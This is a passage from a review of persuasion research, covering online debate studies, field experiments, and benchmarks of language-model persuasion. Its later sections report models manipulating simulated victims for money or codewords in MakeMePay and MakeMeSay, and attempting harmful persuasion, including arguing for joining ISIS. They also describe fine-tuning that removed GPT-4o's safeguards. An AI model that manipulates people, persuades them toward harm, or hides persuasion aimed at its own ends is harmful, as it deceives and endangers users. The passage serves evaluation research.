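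Both studies suggest that reputation matters more when replies are long. This fits the elaboration likelihood model, since a poster who lacks the patience to read a long reply may rely on the reputation score beside the challenger's name. In the earlier study, reputation accounted for 82% of the combined effect of reputation and skill in the shortest quarter of replies, and 89% in the longest. The experiment's evidence comes from only 72 challengers with at least 100 deltas, split into four groups by average reply length.

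Manzoor and colleagues also counted how many of a challenger's points the poster argued against. Posters argued against more points when they could see that the challenger had fewer than 40 deltas, perhaps because a small total made them suspicious. But the counts are rough, because the program that identified these rebuttals found fewer than half of them in a test.

### Position in the discussion

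A challenger's position in the network of replies may matter, as may the number beside their name. In *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát mapped who replied to whom in 3,051 discussions on ChangeMyView, which contained 283,751 comments by 34,907 challengers. They examined the network as it stood just before the poster awarded a delta, and compared each successful challenger with an unsuccessful one who had used similar words.

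Successful challengers had sent slightly more replies than unsuccessful ones (2.14 against 2.02 on average) and received slightly fewer (1.37 against 1.52). The most useful measure of position was the ratio of replies sent to replies received. Adding this ratio to features of the text improved the best program's predictions by about 8%, to an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

*Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* suggests that successful challengers explore other people's views first and then combine them into a better argument. But a challenger may also send more replies because the poster keeps answering, and a poster who keeps answering may already be interested. The preprint says the method measures the "impact" of network position on persuasion. The abstract of the published version calls this a "relationship", which better describes what the data can show.

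To study what happened after a delta, the team also took the increase in replies to successful challengers and subtracted the increase for the matched unsuccessful ones, a method called difference-in-differences. Successful challengers gained about 2.2 more replies, and the result hardly changed when the team left out replies to the winning comment. The method assumes that both groups would have gained replies at the same rate without a delta. That is doubtful, because a good argument would probably have attracted more replies anyway.

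The study's results on length, links and words shared with the post agree with those of Tan and colleagues. Both teams used the same collection of discussions, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Successful challengers also used more positive words (12.4 against 8.6 on average) and more negative words (9.9 against 6.9), and the researchers mention a psychological explanation for each. But successful challengers wrote more, averaging 441 words against 305 for the others. Calculated from these averages, both groups used about 2.8 positive words and 2.2 negative words per hundred, so length accounts for the difference.

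### Taking up the other side's points

Intelligence Squared organises public debates in which two teams speak on stage and the audience votes before and after. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang and colleagues identified the points each team brought to the debate and tracked how often speakers promoted their own points or attacked their opponents'. Winning teams used the discussion more to pursue their opponents' points than to promote their own.

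If the motion were that street parking should be free, the opposing team would do better to answer the claim that fees hurt shops than to repeat its own figures on traffic. A speaker can answer an opponent's point with new material, for example by explaining that fees open up spaces for customers, so this need not conflict with the finding by Tan and colleagues that successful replies bring in words the poster had not used.

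Judging the teams by the votes they gain doesn't fully remove the influence of the audience's starting views. If 60% of the audience supports the motion, 20% opposes it and 20% is undecided, the team for the motion can gain at most 40 percentage points and the team against it 80. A team with weak opponents will also find more to attack, and would probably win whatever it talked about.

Hidey and colleagues (2017) labelled claims in ChangeMyView arguments as interpretation, evaluation, agreement or disagreement, and compared persuasive with unpersuasive messages. According to the summary of their results in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, persuasive writers agreed with something before they disagreed, backed their claims with reasons or evidence, and put arguments of the same type one after another.

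The result on agreement fits Freeborn and colleagues' later finding that deltas were more likely after replies that made concessions. Selection could explain both results, because a challenger can honestly agree only with a poster whose view is fairly close to their own, and who therefore has less far to move.

### Programs that find arguments

Labelling claims and premises by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it, a task called argument mining. In *Changing Views*, Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019) combined argument mining with predicting persuasion on ChangeMyView. They began with simple rules about wording. For example, in "Parking should be free because fees hurt the shops", the word "because" marks what comes before it as a claim and what follows as a premise.

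The team tested the rules on 20 discussions in which experts had marked the claims and premises. When the rules identified a claim, they were right 97% of the time, but they found only 22% of the claims. Adding phrases with a similar structure raised this share to 41%, but then only 68% of the phrases identified as claims were correct. The program found 27% of the premises. Anyone who studies persuasion with labels like these will miss most of the arguments, especially those whose writers don't use words such as "because".

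A separate program classified chains of comments by whether they had ended in a delta. It was right about 85% of the chains it marked as successful, and it found 73% of all the successful ones. However, the chains could include the poster's own answer. In one chain that the program classified correctly, it gave the most weight to a sentence in the last comment that contained the words "changed my view", which announces the result but doesn't explain why the argument worked. Dutta and colleagues also report that the program wrongly classified posters as persuaded when they conceded that the other person might be right and then added a "but".

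In another test, the team gave the program only the beginning of longer chains. Its forecasts improved sharply between the fifth and the seventh comment, perhaps because the comments by then showed how the poster was reacting. A forecast like this might help a challenger decide whether to continue, but not what to write.

Predicting who wins is thus a different task from explaining why. A program can predict success from a side effect of success, such as the poster starting to thank people. A cause, meanwhile, can be nearly useless for prediction. If ten more deltas raise a challenger's chance of success from 3.5% to 4.4%, reputation causes some successes, but more than 95% of replies by challengers with the extra deltas will still fail.

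Researchers now also use language models to label arguments. Freeborn and colleagues used them to identify the strategies in replies and to predict which replies would earn a delta. They warn that a model's biases may affect both the labels and the predictions, making the strategies look more predictive than they are. The label "logical reasoning and evidence" may also cover replies that mention evidence without using it well.

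### Stories

Studies of ChangeMyView differ on whether telling a story helps to change someone's mind. Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found no strong connection between stories and deltas, and Nabhani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Nabhani and three colleagues at the University of Groningen re-examined the question in *ARGUS* and found a clear connection.

Seven students read 620 posts and comments and decided whether each contained a story. The researchers kept the students' disagreements in the scores, so a comment in which three of the seven found a story scored 3/7. They trained a program on these scores and applied it to 963,253 comments, again from the collection by Tan and colleagues.

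A comment whose story score was one standard deviation higher had 1.57 times the odds of earning a delta, after the team adjusted for its length and for differences between authors and between posters. About 1.1% of comments in the collection earned a delta, and multiplying those odds by 1.57 gives a chance of about 1.8%.

The team also scored features of the stories. Comments that made readers curious about missing details did best, with the odds of success multiplied by 1.82 for each standard deviation increase in curiosity. Suspense helped a little, and clear characters and an orderly sequence of events made almost no difference. Surprise slightly reduced the odds when the team scored it on a scale, but raised them by about half when they recorded only whether it was present. The team attributes this difference to the information lost in a yes-or-no measure. Surprise, suspense and curiosity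 may also often occur together, which would make it hard for the analysis to separate their effects reliably.

The researchers attribute the conflict with earlier studies partly to their finer scoring. This can't be the whole explanation, because stories were clearly associated with deltas even on their yes-or-no measure (1.86 times the odds). Their program may be better at recognising stories on ChangeMyView than the one Antoniak and colleagues had released, which did worse on the comments that the students labelled. But the students often disagreed with one another, and their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

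The choice of comparison may also have produced some of the result. Tan and colleagues compared two substantial replies to the same post. *ARGUS* compared successful comments with nearly all the others on the forum, including brief questions, asides and probably the posters' own answers. Half the comments are no longer than 59 words. Many of these neither tell a story nor seriously try to change anyone's mind, so a program that picks out stories will also leave out many comments that were not real attempts at persuasion. Adjusting for length removes only part of this problem.

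People also need events to tell a story about, and those events may be persuasive by themselves. In an example from *ARGUS*, a poster argued that "be yourself" is useless advice before a date. A challenger described trying to act like the person each date seemed to want, and accepting the advice only after hearing it repeatedly from relatives, friends and finally a date. The poster awarded a delta and mentioned the example. The story may have persuaded the poster, or it may have been enough to learn that the advice had worked for someone. To find out, a researcher would have to give some readers the same facts without the story.

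## Experiments in which people try to persuade other people online

Random assignment can remove some of the doubt about why a reply on ChangeMyView or another debate site succeeded, but only for the factors the researcher randomises. In several well-known experiments, the participants still decided much of what happened.

### Asking a stranger for money

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) set up 1,017 typed conversations between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each pair, one worker tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The persuaders received tips on strategy, with sample sentences, while their partners knew only that they would discuss a charity. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to their full payment for the task. The average donation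 was 35 cents.

In one conversation, the persuader described the charity's work with Syrian children and said they would donate too. They added that if their partner gave the full 30 cents, they could hardly give less. The partner agreed that both should give 30 cents.

Of the workers whom others tried to persuade, 54% donated. Some might have donated anyway, and the study had no control group that received the request without a conversation, so we don't know how many donated because of the conversation.

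The experiment randomized only who persuaded and who listened. This prevented persuaders from picking partners who seemed generous. It also means that the roles probably explain why a smaller share of persuaders (42%) than listeners donated, perhaps because nobody was asking the persuaders to. But both groups discussed the charity, so comparing them doesn't show how the conversation affected donations.

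The persuaders chose their own strategies. Four research assistants labelled the sentences in 300 of the conversations, using ten categories of strategy such as emotional appeals, personal stories and questions about the partner's experience of giving. Only explaining how to donate had a significant link with donations. Wang and colleagues point out that partners who had already decided to give may have asked how to do it, which would have prompted the explanation. The link could also be due to luck, since ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

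The team also looked for strategies that suited particular personalities. Emotional appeals, for example, were associated with more donations from extroverts. But ten strategies and five personality traits make 50 combinations, of which two or three would look significant by chance. The team warns against reading much into these results. To find out whether emotional appeals work on extroverts, a researcher would have to assign the appeals at random.

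The study is more informative about the gap between what people say and what they do. In the labelled conversations, 236 people agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised. (The paper reports these groups as 43% and 11%, but they are 37% and 9% of the 236.) Recording only the chat would have meant counting all 88 as successes.

### The same message for everyone

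To isolate the effect of an argument, researchers usually replace conversation with a static message, a text or video that participants can't reply to, and show it to a random part of their sample. Coppock collects 23 such experiments on subjects from immigration to drone strikes. The typical effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be 2.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale with a standard deviation of 25.

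He calls the pattern "persuasion in parallel," meaning that people who disagree move in the same direction and by similar amounts. The amounts can still differ. In the flat-tax experiment, Republicans in the online sample moved 1.13 points on the seven-point scale and Democrats moved 0.54. Among the policy professionals, Republicans moved 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29, though the estimate for Democrats is too imprecise to rule out no change.

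In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), five political scientists debated what such results mean. John Sides asked whether movement still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other, or whether motivated reasoning is holding the slower party back. Diana Mutz wondered how parallel persuasion could ever produce agreement. If a message raises support for a policy from 30% to 35% in one party and from 70% to 75% in the other, it has persuaded people in both, but the gap between the parties is still 40 points.

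Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about which side supports what. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. He doesn't count such cues as persuasive information because they contain no reason for or against the bill. Eunji Kim objected that most political messages today contain group cues, so his finding would apply to relatively few of them. James Druckman replied that a message's content can still matter when a cue is present.

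Participants in these experiments also have little choice but to read the message, whereas outside an experiment they could scroll past it. Sides noted that experiments in natural settings probably find smaller effects than surveys do.

The effects also vary in how long they last. Ten days after reading the flat-tax article, Republicans in the online sample had kept 80% of the original shift and Democrats 58%, while the policy professionals had kept less than half. In the one study where Coppock also measured opinions after 30 days, the effect had shrunk by day 10 but did not shrink further.

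### Does contrary evidence make people dig in?

The idea that contrary evidence backfires became well known largely because of a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes the five experiments they ran in 2005 and 2006 with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read a mock news article in which a politician made a doubtful claim, for example about the Iraq war or stem cell research. For some students, chosen at random, the article also contained a passage that debunked the claim. In two of the five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among those already inclined to hold it.

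The two researchers had concluded that corrections may fail and can sometimes make matters worse. Journalists often presented this as a general rule. ABC News, for instance, reported that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. According to Poynter (2016), an early version of their study tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people. A correction backfired on only one topic, the belief that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that effect disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and reported that no correction backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs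 on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to study the effect of correcting a claim Donald Trump had made about crime. The correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate whichever candidate they supported. *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) reports an independent attempt to replicate another backfire, which Nyhan and Reifler had found in a 2015 study of the flu vaccine. Later researchers list this attempt among the failed replications.

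Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, suggest that unreliable measurement may often explain why some careful researchers saw a backfire. Someone who has never thought about whether Marmite contains meat (one of the false claims in their study) might rate their belief at 4 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks. If they read a correction in between, the correction will seem to have backfired.

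To test this, the team asked 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another to rate 21 false claims twice, three weeks apart. Only some participants saw corrections after their first ratings. No claim backfired more often among people who saw corrections than among people who didn't. The claims that seemed to backfire most were the ones people rated least consistently without a correction, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between backfiring and consistency. How important people thought a claim was, or how strongly they believed it at first, made no detectable difference, although according to the theory people will defend the beliefs they care about.

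Only the larger experiment assigned people to the two groups at random. Both experiments used ordinary online volunteers and did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists, who might react differently. But most studies that reported a backfire also used samples of this kind. Swire-Thompson and colleagues add that backfires in which people defend their worldview have appeared only in subgroups, and that the subgroups differ between studies, as one would expect if chance produced the effect.

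Strong evidence now suggests that corrections don't commonly backfire. Nyhan offers other explanations for why false beliefs still persist for years. One is that the effects of corrections fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to its earlier level. Another is that corrections seldom reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

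Even people who accept a correction may keep their opinion about the policy. They might learn that crime has fallen and decide that their party deserves the credit, or that the figures are untrustworthy.

### A month of tweets from the other side

A steady stream of opposing opinion might backfire even if single corrections rarely do. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) recruited 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset of each party $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposite side, though participants did not know this when they accepted. To check that people were reading, the team paid them to take weekly quizzes about the tweets and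 to identify an animal whose picture the account had posted and then deleted.

The team measured opinions with ten statements on policy, each on a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer ended the month 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats who received it ended 0.02 points more liberal than other Democrats, which is indistinguishable from no change.

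These averages include people who turned the offer down (43% of the Republicans), so the effect on those who saw the tweets was probably larger. The team's highest estimate, for the 53 Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly, is 0.60 points. That is probably too high, because it attributes the whole group's shift to those 53 and none of it to Republicans who followed the account all month but got a question wrong.

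Bail and colleagues describe a difference between Republicans and Democrats, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The result was significant for Republicans and not for Democrats, which doesn't by itself show that the two groups reacted differently. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the difference close to the 5% significance threshold, so chance could fairly easily explain it.

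This experiment's results and Wood and Porter's may both be right, because the experiments tested different things. A correction contains a fact and usually a source. The retweets came from prominent members of the other party, and many must have shown readers where each party stood. That makes them partly group cues, the kind of message that Coppock expects to push people apart. Bail and colleagues mention that a dislike of elites may have driven the result, and that they cannot rule out an effect of seeing more politics of any kind. Also, no one in the experiment tried to persuade a particular Republican through a back-and-forth conversation.

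### Conversations between opponents

Several members of the same team later tested what happens when ordinary opponents talk to each other. In *Reducing Political Polarization in the United States with a Mobile Chat Platform* (2023), Combs and colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans to discuss a divisive policy issue in an anonymous chat with a member of the other party. Others, chosen at random, wrote an essay on the same questions. Those who chatted became less polarised than those who wrote the essay, so thinking about the topic doesn't explain the difference by itself.

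The decrease was larger after more civil conversations. This finding has the same limitation as *Persuasion for Good*, because the researchers did not assign people to be civil. Those who were already softening towards the other party may have found it easier to be polite.

A fall in polarisation is also different from persuasion. Polarisation usually covers how warmly people feel about the other party as well as what they think of its policies, and someone can decide that her opponents are decent people and still think they are wrong about guns. In *Conversation Among Critics*, Sides mentions cooperative games that reduce hostility between the parties, and suggests they may work by giving players new information about the other side, namely that "these people aren't so bad".

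Sides also discusses organised events where citizens read balanced material and debate it in groups. These events appear to change attitudes and reduce hostility. Because they combine information with discussion, researchers have to separate the effects of the two, and he cites a study in which the discussion itself seemed to matter. The comparison with an essay in the study by Combs and colleagues has the same purpose, and is much more informative than comparing a conversation with nothing.

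### Campaigners at the door

Political campaigns have tried to persuade strangers for decades, so they offer a useful benchmark for online persuasion, although they do much of their work on doorsteps and by telephone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on how campaign contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate. In a field experiment, people receive the message in their normal surroundings, often without knowing they are in a study. The average effect in general elections was zero. The paper also reports nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

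An op-ed can change opinions on the flat tax while a campaigner fails to change votes in a general election. Few voters have firm views on tax design, but by the time of a general election nearly all know which party they prefer, and the ballot shows each candidate's party. Mother Jones, reporting on the research, attributes the campaigner's failure to these party cues. Advertising a few months before an election seemed to work at first, but the effect had disappeared by election day. An experimenter who surveyed voters only once, soon after the contact, would have concluded that the advertising worked.

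Even when the average effect of persuasion is zero, some voters may respond. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), a brief for campaigners, describes how the organisation Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find such voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. Choosing the groups that responded best in an early experiment would normally exaggerate the effect, because some groups do well by luck, but follow-up studies found that the same voters remained persuadable until election day.

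Deep canvassing is the best-known success in door-to-door persuasion. Canvassers listen without judging, ask voters about their own experiences and share personal stories. *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), by the same two researchers, tested the method in Florida. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months, longer than the effects of most campaign messages about candidates. The canvassers were not trying to change anyone's vote, and voters may have discussed transgender people less often than candidates.

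*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) then tested what made the method work. Conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Adding a non-judgemental exchange of stories moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for at least four months. The studies of ChangeMyView could only show that comments with stories won more deltas. This experiment assigned voters to the exchange of stories at random, so a selection effect can't explain the result. However, the stories may have helped partly through the information they conveyed.

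Canvassing mainly requires people's time. A canvasser needs training, can talk to only one voter at a time, and spends much of the day at doors that nobody opens. A written message has a similar effect on average, and sending it to another reader costs almost nothing, but the effect usually fades sooner.

### Which effects can be compared

The results in standard deviations are the easiest to compare because they all measure attitude change relative to a randomly chosen control group, but researchers measured some within minutes and others after months. The effect of a static message shrinks from 0.1 standard deviations to between 0.03 and 0.05 after ten days, which is smaller than the effect of deep canvassing after four months.

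Votes and donations are behaviour and need their own comparisons. *Persuasion for Good* had no control group, so the share of people who donated isn't an effect size.

| Design | Control group | Result | Can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static message (Coppock) | No persuasive message | About 0.1 standard deviations towards the message | Other attitude shifts, if researchers measured them equally soon |
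| Month of opposing tweets (Bail and colleagues) | No offer to follow the account | Republicans 0.11 standard deviations away from the tweets, Democrats no detectable change | Other attitude shifts, with caution, since the tweets were partly group cues |
| Deep canvassing | No such conversation | About 0.08 standard deviations, lasting at least four months | Other attitude shifts after a similar delay |
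| Corrections (Swire-Thompson and colleagues) | No correction | Weaker belief in false claims, no backfire | Other measures of factual belief, but not of opinion |
| Chat between opponents (Combs and colleagues) | Essay on the same questions | Less polarisation | Other measures of polarisation |
| Campaign contact (Kalla and Broockman) | No contact | Zero on average | Other field experiments on votes |
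| Request for a donation (Wang and colleagues) | None | 54% donated | Nothing, because the effect is unknown |

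## Benchmarks and developers' tests of persuasive ability

Experiments with people take time and money, and researchers would have to repeat them for every new language model. Researchers can test models more cheaply using records of human debate. Votes on Debate.org and deltas on ChangeMyView mark the arguments that succeeded, so researchers can check whether a model recognises those arguments, or compare its own replies with them. Other tests involve no people and have one model try to persuade another. Few of these tests measure whether a person's mind changed, so their value depends on how well their results match those of experiments with people.

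### Recognising a winning argument

A model that can predict which arguments convince which people could help a propagandist choose a message for each reader. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested four language models for this ability on 833 political debates from Debate.org. Many debates had titles such as "Abortion", which don't show what either side was defending, so the team wrote a clear proposition for each. Voters on the site had recorded who made the more convincing arguments and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Each answer could be "Pro", "Con" or "Tie", so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

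GPT-4 picked the side that most voters had found more convincing in 60.5% of debates. Individual voters agreed with the majority 60.7% of the time, so GPT-4 did about as well as a single voter. Llama 2 scored 24.9%, which is worse than guessing. Matching a single voter is a modest achievement, because voters often disagreed and their own beliefs strongly influenced their votes. The earlier study *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* used only clearer cases, leaving out ties and debates decided by a single vote, and kept 2,606 of 77,655 debates.

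Rescala and colleagues also described a voter to the models and asked which side the voter would agree with after reading the debate. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and paid crowdworkers 40%. But many voters who agree with a side after a debate already agreed with it beforehand, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model could predict what would persuade them. The models correctly predicted the opinions voters held before the debate only 41% to 43% of the time, while a conventional program trained on the voters' profiles reached 58%.

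Forecasting deltas comes closer to predicting persuasion, because a delta records a change of mind. Freeborn and colleagues cut off discussions on ChangeMyView at a random point and asked two versions of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, how likely the poster was to change their mind. They converted the answers to probabilities and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the poster awards a delta and 0.64 if they don't, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

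The larger version scored 0.312 and the smaller one 0.282, both worse than always saying 50%. After the team used some of the data to rescale the forecasts, the scores improved to 0.238 and 0.236. To compare them with a simple reference forecast, the team used the skill score,

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the model}}{\text{Brier score of the reference}}$$

which is positive if the model beats the reference. Even after rescaling, both versions had slightly negative skill (−0.030 and −0.022), which implies a score of about 0.231 for the reference. Adding the strategies used in each reply, such as making concessions, improved the predictions. The paper doesn't give a Brier score for the combined forecasts, however, so it is unclear whether they beat the reference.

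Recognising a good argument and writing one are also different abilities. Rescala and colleagues treat recognition as a stand-in for a model's ability to target messages, because researchers can test it quickly without recruiting new participants. But a model that fails to predict a crowd's votes could still write a convincing reply.

### Rating a model's replies against people's

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published with the model to report on its safety tests, describes a test of persuasive writing based on ChangeMyView. OpenAI collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive replies by users, and had models reply to the same posts. One poster, for example, thinks guests should take off their shoes by default. Human evaluators read a post with one reply, written by a person or a model, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

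The result is a percentile, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. The AUC used to measure how well deltas are predicted is the same kind of measure. Suppose evaluators rate three human replies 2, 3 and 4, and three model replies 3, 4 and 4. Of the nine possible pairs of a model reply and a human reply, the model's is rated higher in five, the human's in one, and three are ties. The model scores 5/9, or the 56th percentile, if only clear wins count, and 6.5/9, or the 72nd, if each tie counts as half a win. Ties are common on a five-point scale, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats them.

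OpenAI placed its models between the 80th and 90th percentiles in both the o1 card and the *o3-mini system card*. Its threshold for clearly superhuman performance was the 95th percentile. Earlier models did worse. The 2022 ChatGPT model reached only the 38th percentile, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*.

A percentile shows how often evaluators rate the model's reply higher than a human's, but not how much higher. If every human reply got a 2 and every model reply got a 3, the model would be at the 100th percentile even though evaluators found its replies only middling. The result also depends on which human replies OpenAI chose. Its instructions mention "persuasive human responses", while its definition of the percentile mentions a random human response. Few replies on the forum win a delta, so beating the typical reply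 would be much easier than beating the successful ones.

The evaluators were also not the people whose views the replies disputed. Someone who already wears shoes indoors can give full marks to a reply defending the habit without having changed her mind. Evaluators may also reward features that people associate with persuasion, such as length. If models write longer or tidier replies than people do, those features may explain part of their advantage. For the biology tests in the o1 card, OpenAI formatted the experts' answers to control for style, but it describes no such step for ChangeMyView.

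The posts in a test, along with the replies that won deltas, may also be in the model's training data, because the forum is public and researchers have shared a large collection of its discussions since 2016. A model that repeats a winning argument from its training data can still persuade someone, but the test would then overstate how well the model handles views that weren't in that data. The same problem affects tests that use old Debate.org votes. Rescala and colleagues told the models that they had no information from after the date of the debate, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. Using only posts written after the model was trained would solve the problem, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this.

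In a separate test, evaluators compared short political messages by two models and chose the more persuasive one. They preferred o1 to the older GPT-4o in 47.1% of comparisons according to the o1 card, but in 53.3% according to the o3-mini card. Both figures are close to 50%, so they are weak evidence that either model was more persuasive. The 47.1% figure is for a version of o1 without its final safety measures, because the released version refused to write the messages.

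Anthropic's 2024 study *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* measured attitude change more directly. Esin Durmus and her colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument for it written by a person or a Claude model, and then asked again. Later generations of Claude changed readers' views more, and arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the most capable version at the time, were about as persuasive as those written by people. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues point out that neither this study nor OpenAI's test includes personalisation, because the writer knows nothing about the person judging the message.

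### Models persuading models

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human reader with a second language model. One model argues for a claim, and the other plays the listener and reports how much it agrees. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both did 30% better than Claude 3 Haiku. Llama and GPT-4o differed much more as listeners, with GPT-4o over 50% more resistant when the persuader argued for misinformation.

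Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran an adapted version in which the two models exchange seven messages, and the listener rates its support for the claim on a five-point scale before and after. They divide the change by the largest change that was possible in that direction. If support rises, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{5 - \text{before}}$$

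A listener who goes from 2 to 4 gives the persuader a score of 2/3, while one who goes from 4 to 5 gives it a score of 1. This avoids penalising the persuader when the listener had little room to move, but the smaller change gets the higher score.

OpenAI uses simulated listeners in two games that test manipulation. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without its final safety measures got a payment in 79% of conversations but only 9% of the available money, or about $11 per payment. For o1, the safety measures raised the share of conversations with a payment from 24% to 27% but lowered the share of money obtained from 5% to 4%.

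In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without realising what the game is about. The same version of o3-mini won 73% of the time. OpenAI says more intelligent models seem to do better at this game. But getting someone to say a word is quite different from changing their opinion, and a model could be good at only one of them.

Results depend heavily on which model is the listener. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models vary far more in how easily they change their minds than in how well they persuade. In difficult moral dilemmas, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B together changed their original decision almost half the time, while other models mostly kept theirs. Using the same listener in every conversation lets researchers compare persuaders, but it doesn't show how many people they would persuade, because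 a listener that gives in easily raises every persuader's score.

### Whether a model will try

A model that argues badly can still do harm if it sends its arguments to enough people. Kowal and colleagues therefore built the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. The test has 600 topics, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts such as murder and torture. The tested model is told to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, whose belief in the claim is between 0 and 20 out of 100. GPT-4o also judges whether each message was an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks for refusals.

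All the tested models tried to persuade the user on harmless topics. On the most harmful ones, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused almost every time, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful topics, but it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently covered helping with a crime better than persuading someone else to commit one.

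These safeguards were also easy to remove. After the team trained GPT-4o further to undo them, the model attempted to persuade on 93% to 100% of topics, depending on the kind of harm. The team used OpenAI's own service for customising models, so an outsider could have done the same.

To check the evaluator, three researchers labelled a sample of messages themselves. The evaluator agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. It was much worse at judging the strength of a persuasion attempt. When the team told GPT-4o how persuasive to be and asked the evaluator to identify that level, accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a scale with 100 degrees, where guessing would give 1%. The evaluator often answered 85 regardless of the strength requested. These results are a reason to distrust small differences in persuasiveness scores from any model judge (a language model that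 rates texts in place of people).

Kowal and colleagues also distinguish obeying an explicit instruction from what many people fear, that a model might begin to persuade users for its own ends and hide it. A model that refuses every harmful instruction could still do that.

### How well the tests agree

If all these tests measured the same ability, they would rank the models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by running nine published tests on the same 15 models, including some released in 2026. One test gave unstable results. Among the other eight, the average Spearman correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, around 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. Across all nine tests, seven different models came first at least once.

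Random noise explains little of this disagreement. A noisy test can't correlate perfectly even with another test of the same ability, so the team estimated how closely two tests would agree without noise:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}$$

Here ρ is the observed correlation, and the two r's are the tests' reliabilities, which measure how closely one half of a test's items reproduces the ranking from the other half. The test adapted from *Persuade Me if You Can* has a reliability of 0.98, and a test in which models persuade a simulated person to eat less meat has one of 0.82. Their rankings correlate at 0.56, which the formula raises to about 0.62. The team used cautious estimates of reliability, which make the correction larger, but the average across all pairs rose only from 0.25 to 0.29.

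Refusals also explain some of the low correlation. Dementaviciute and colleagues count a refusal as a failure to persuade, so their scores reflect what people would encounter when using the model. When they left refusals out, the average correlation rose to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every game of MakeMeSay, although OpenAI had described the game as a way to measure persuasive harm without requiring the model to break any rules.

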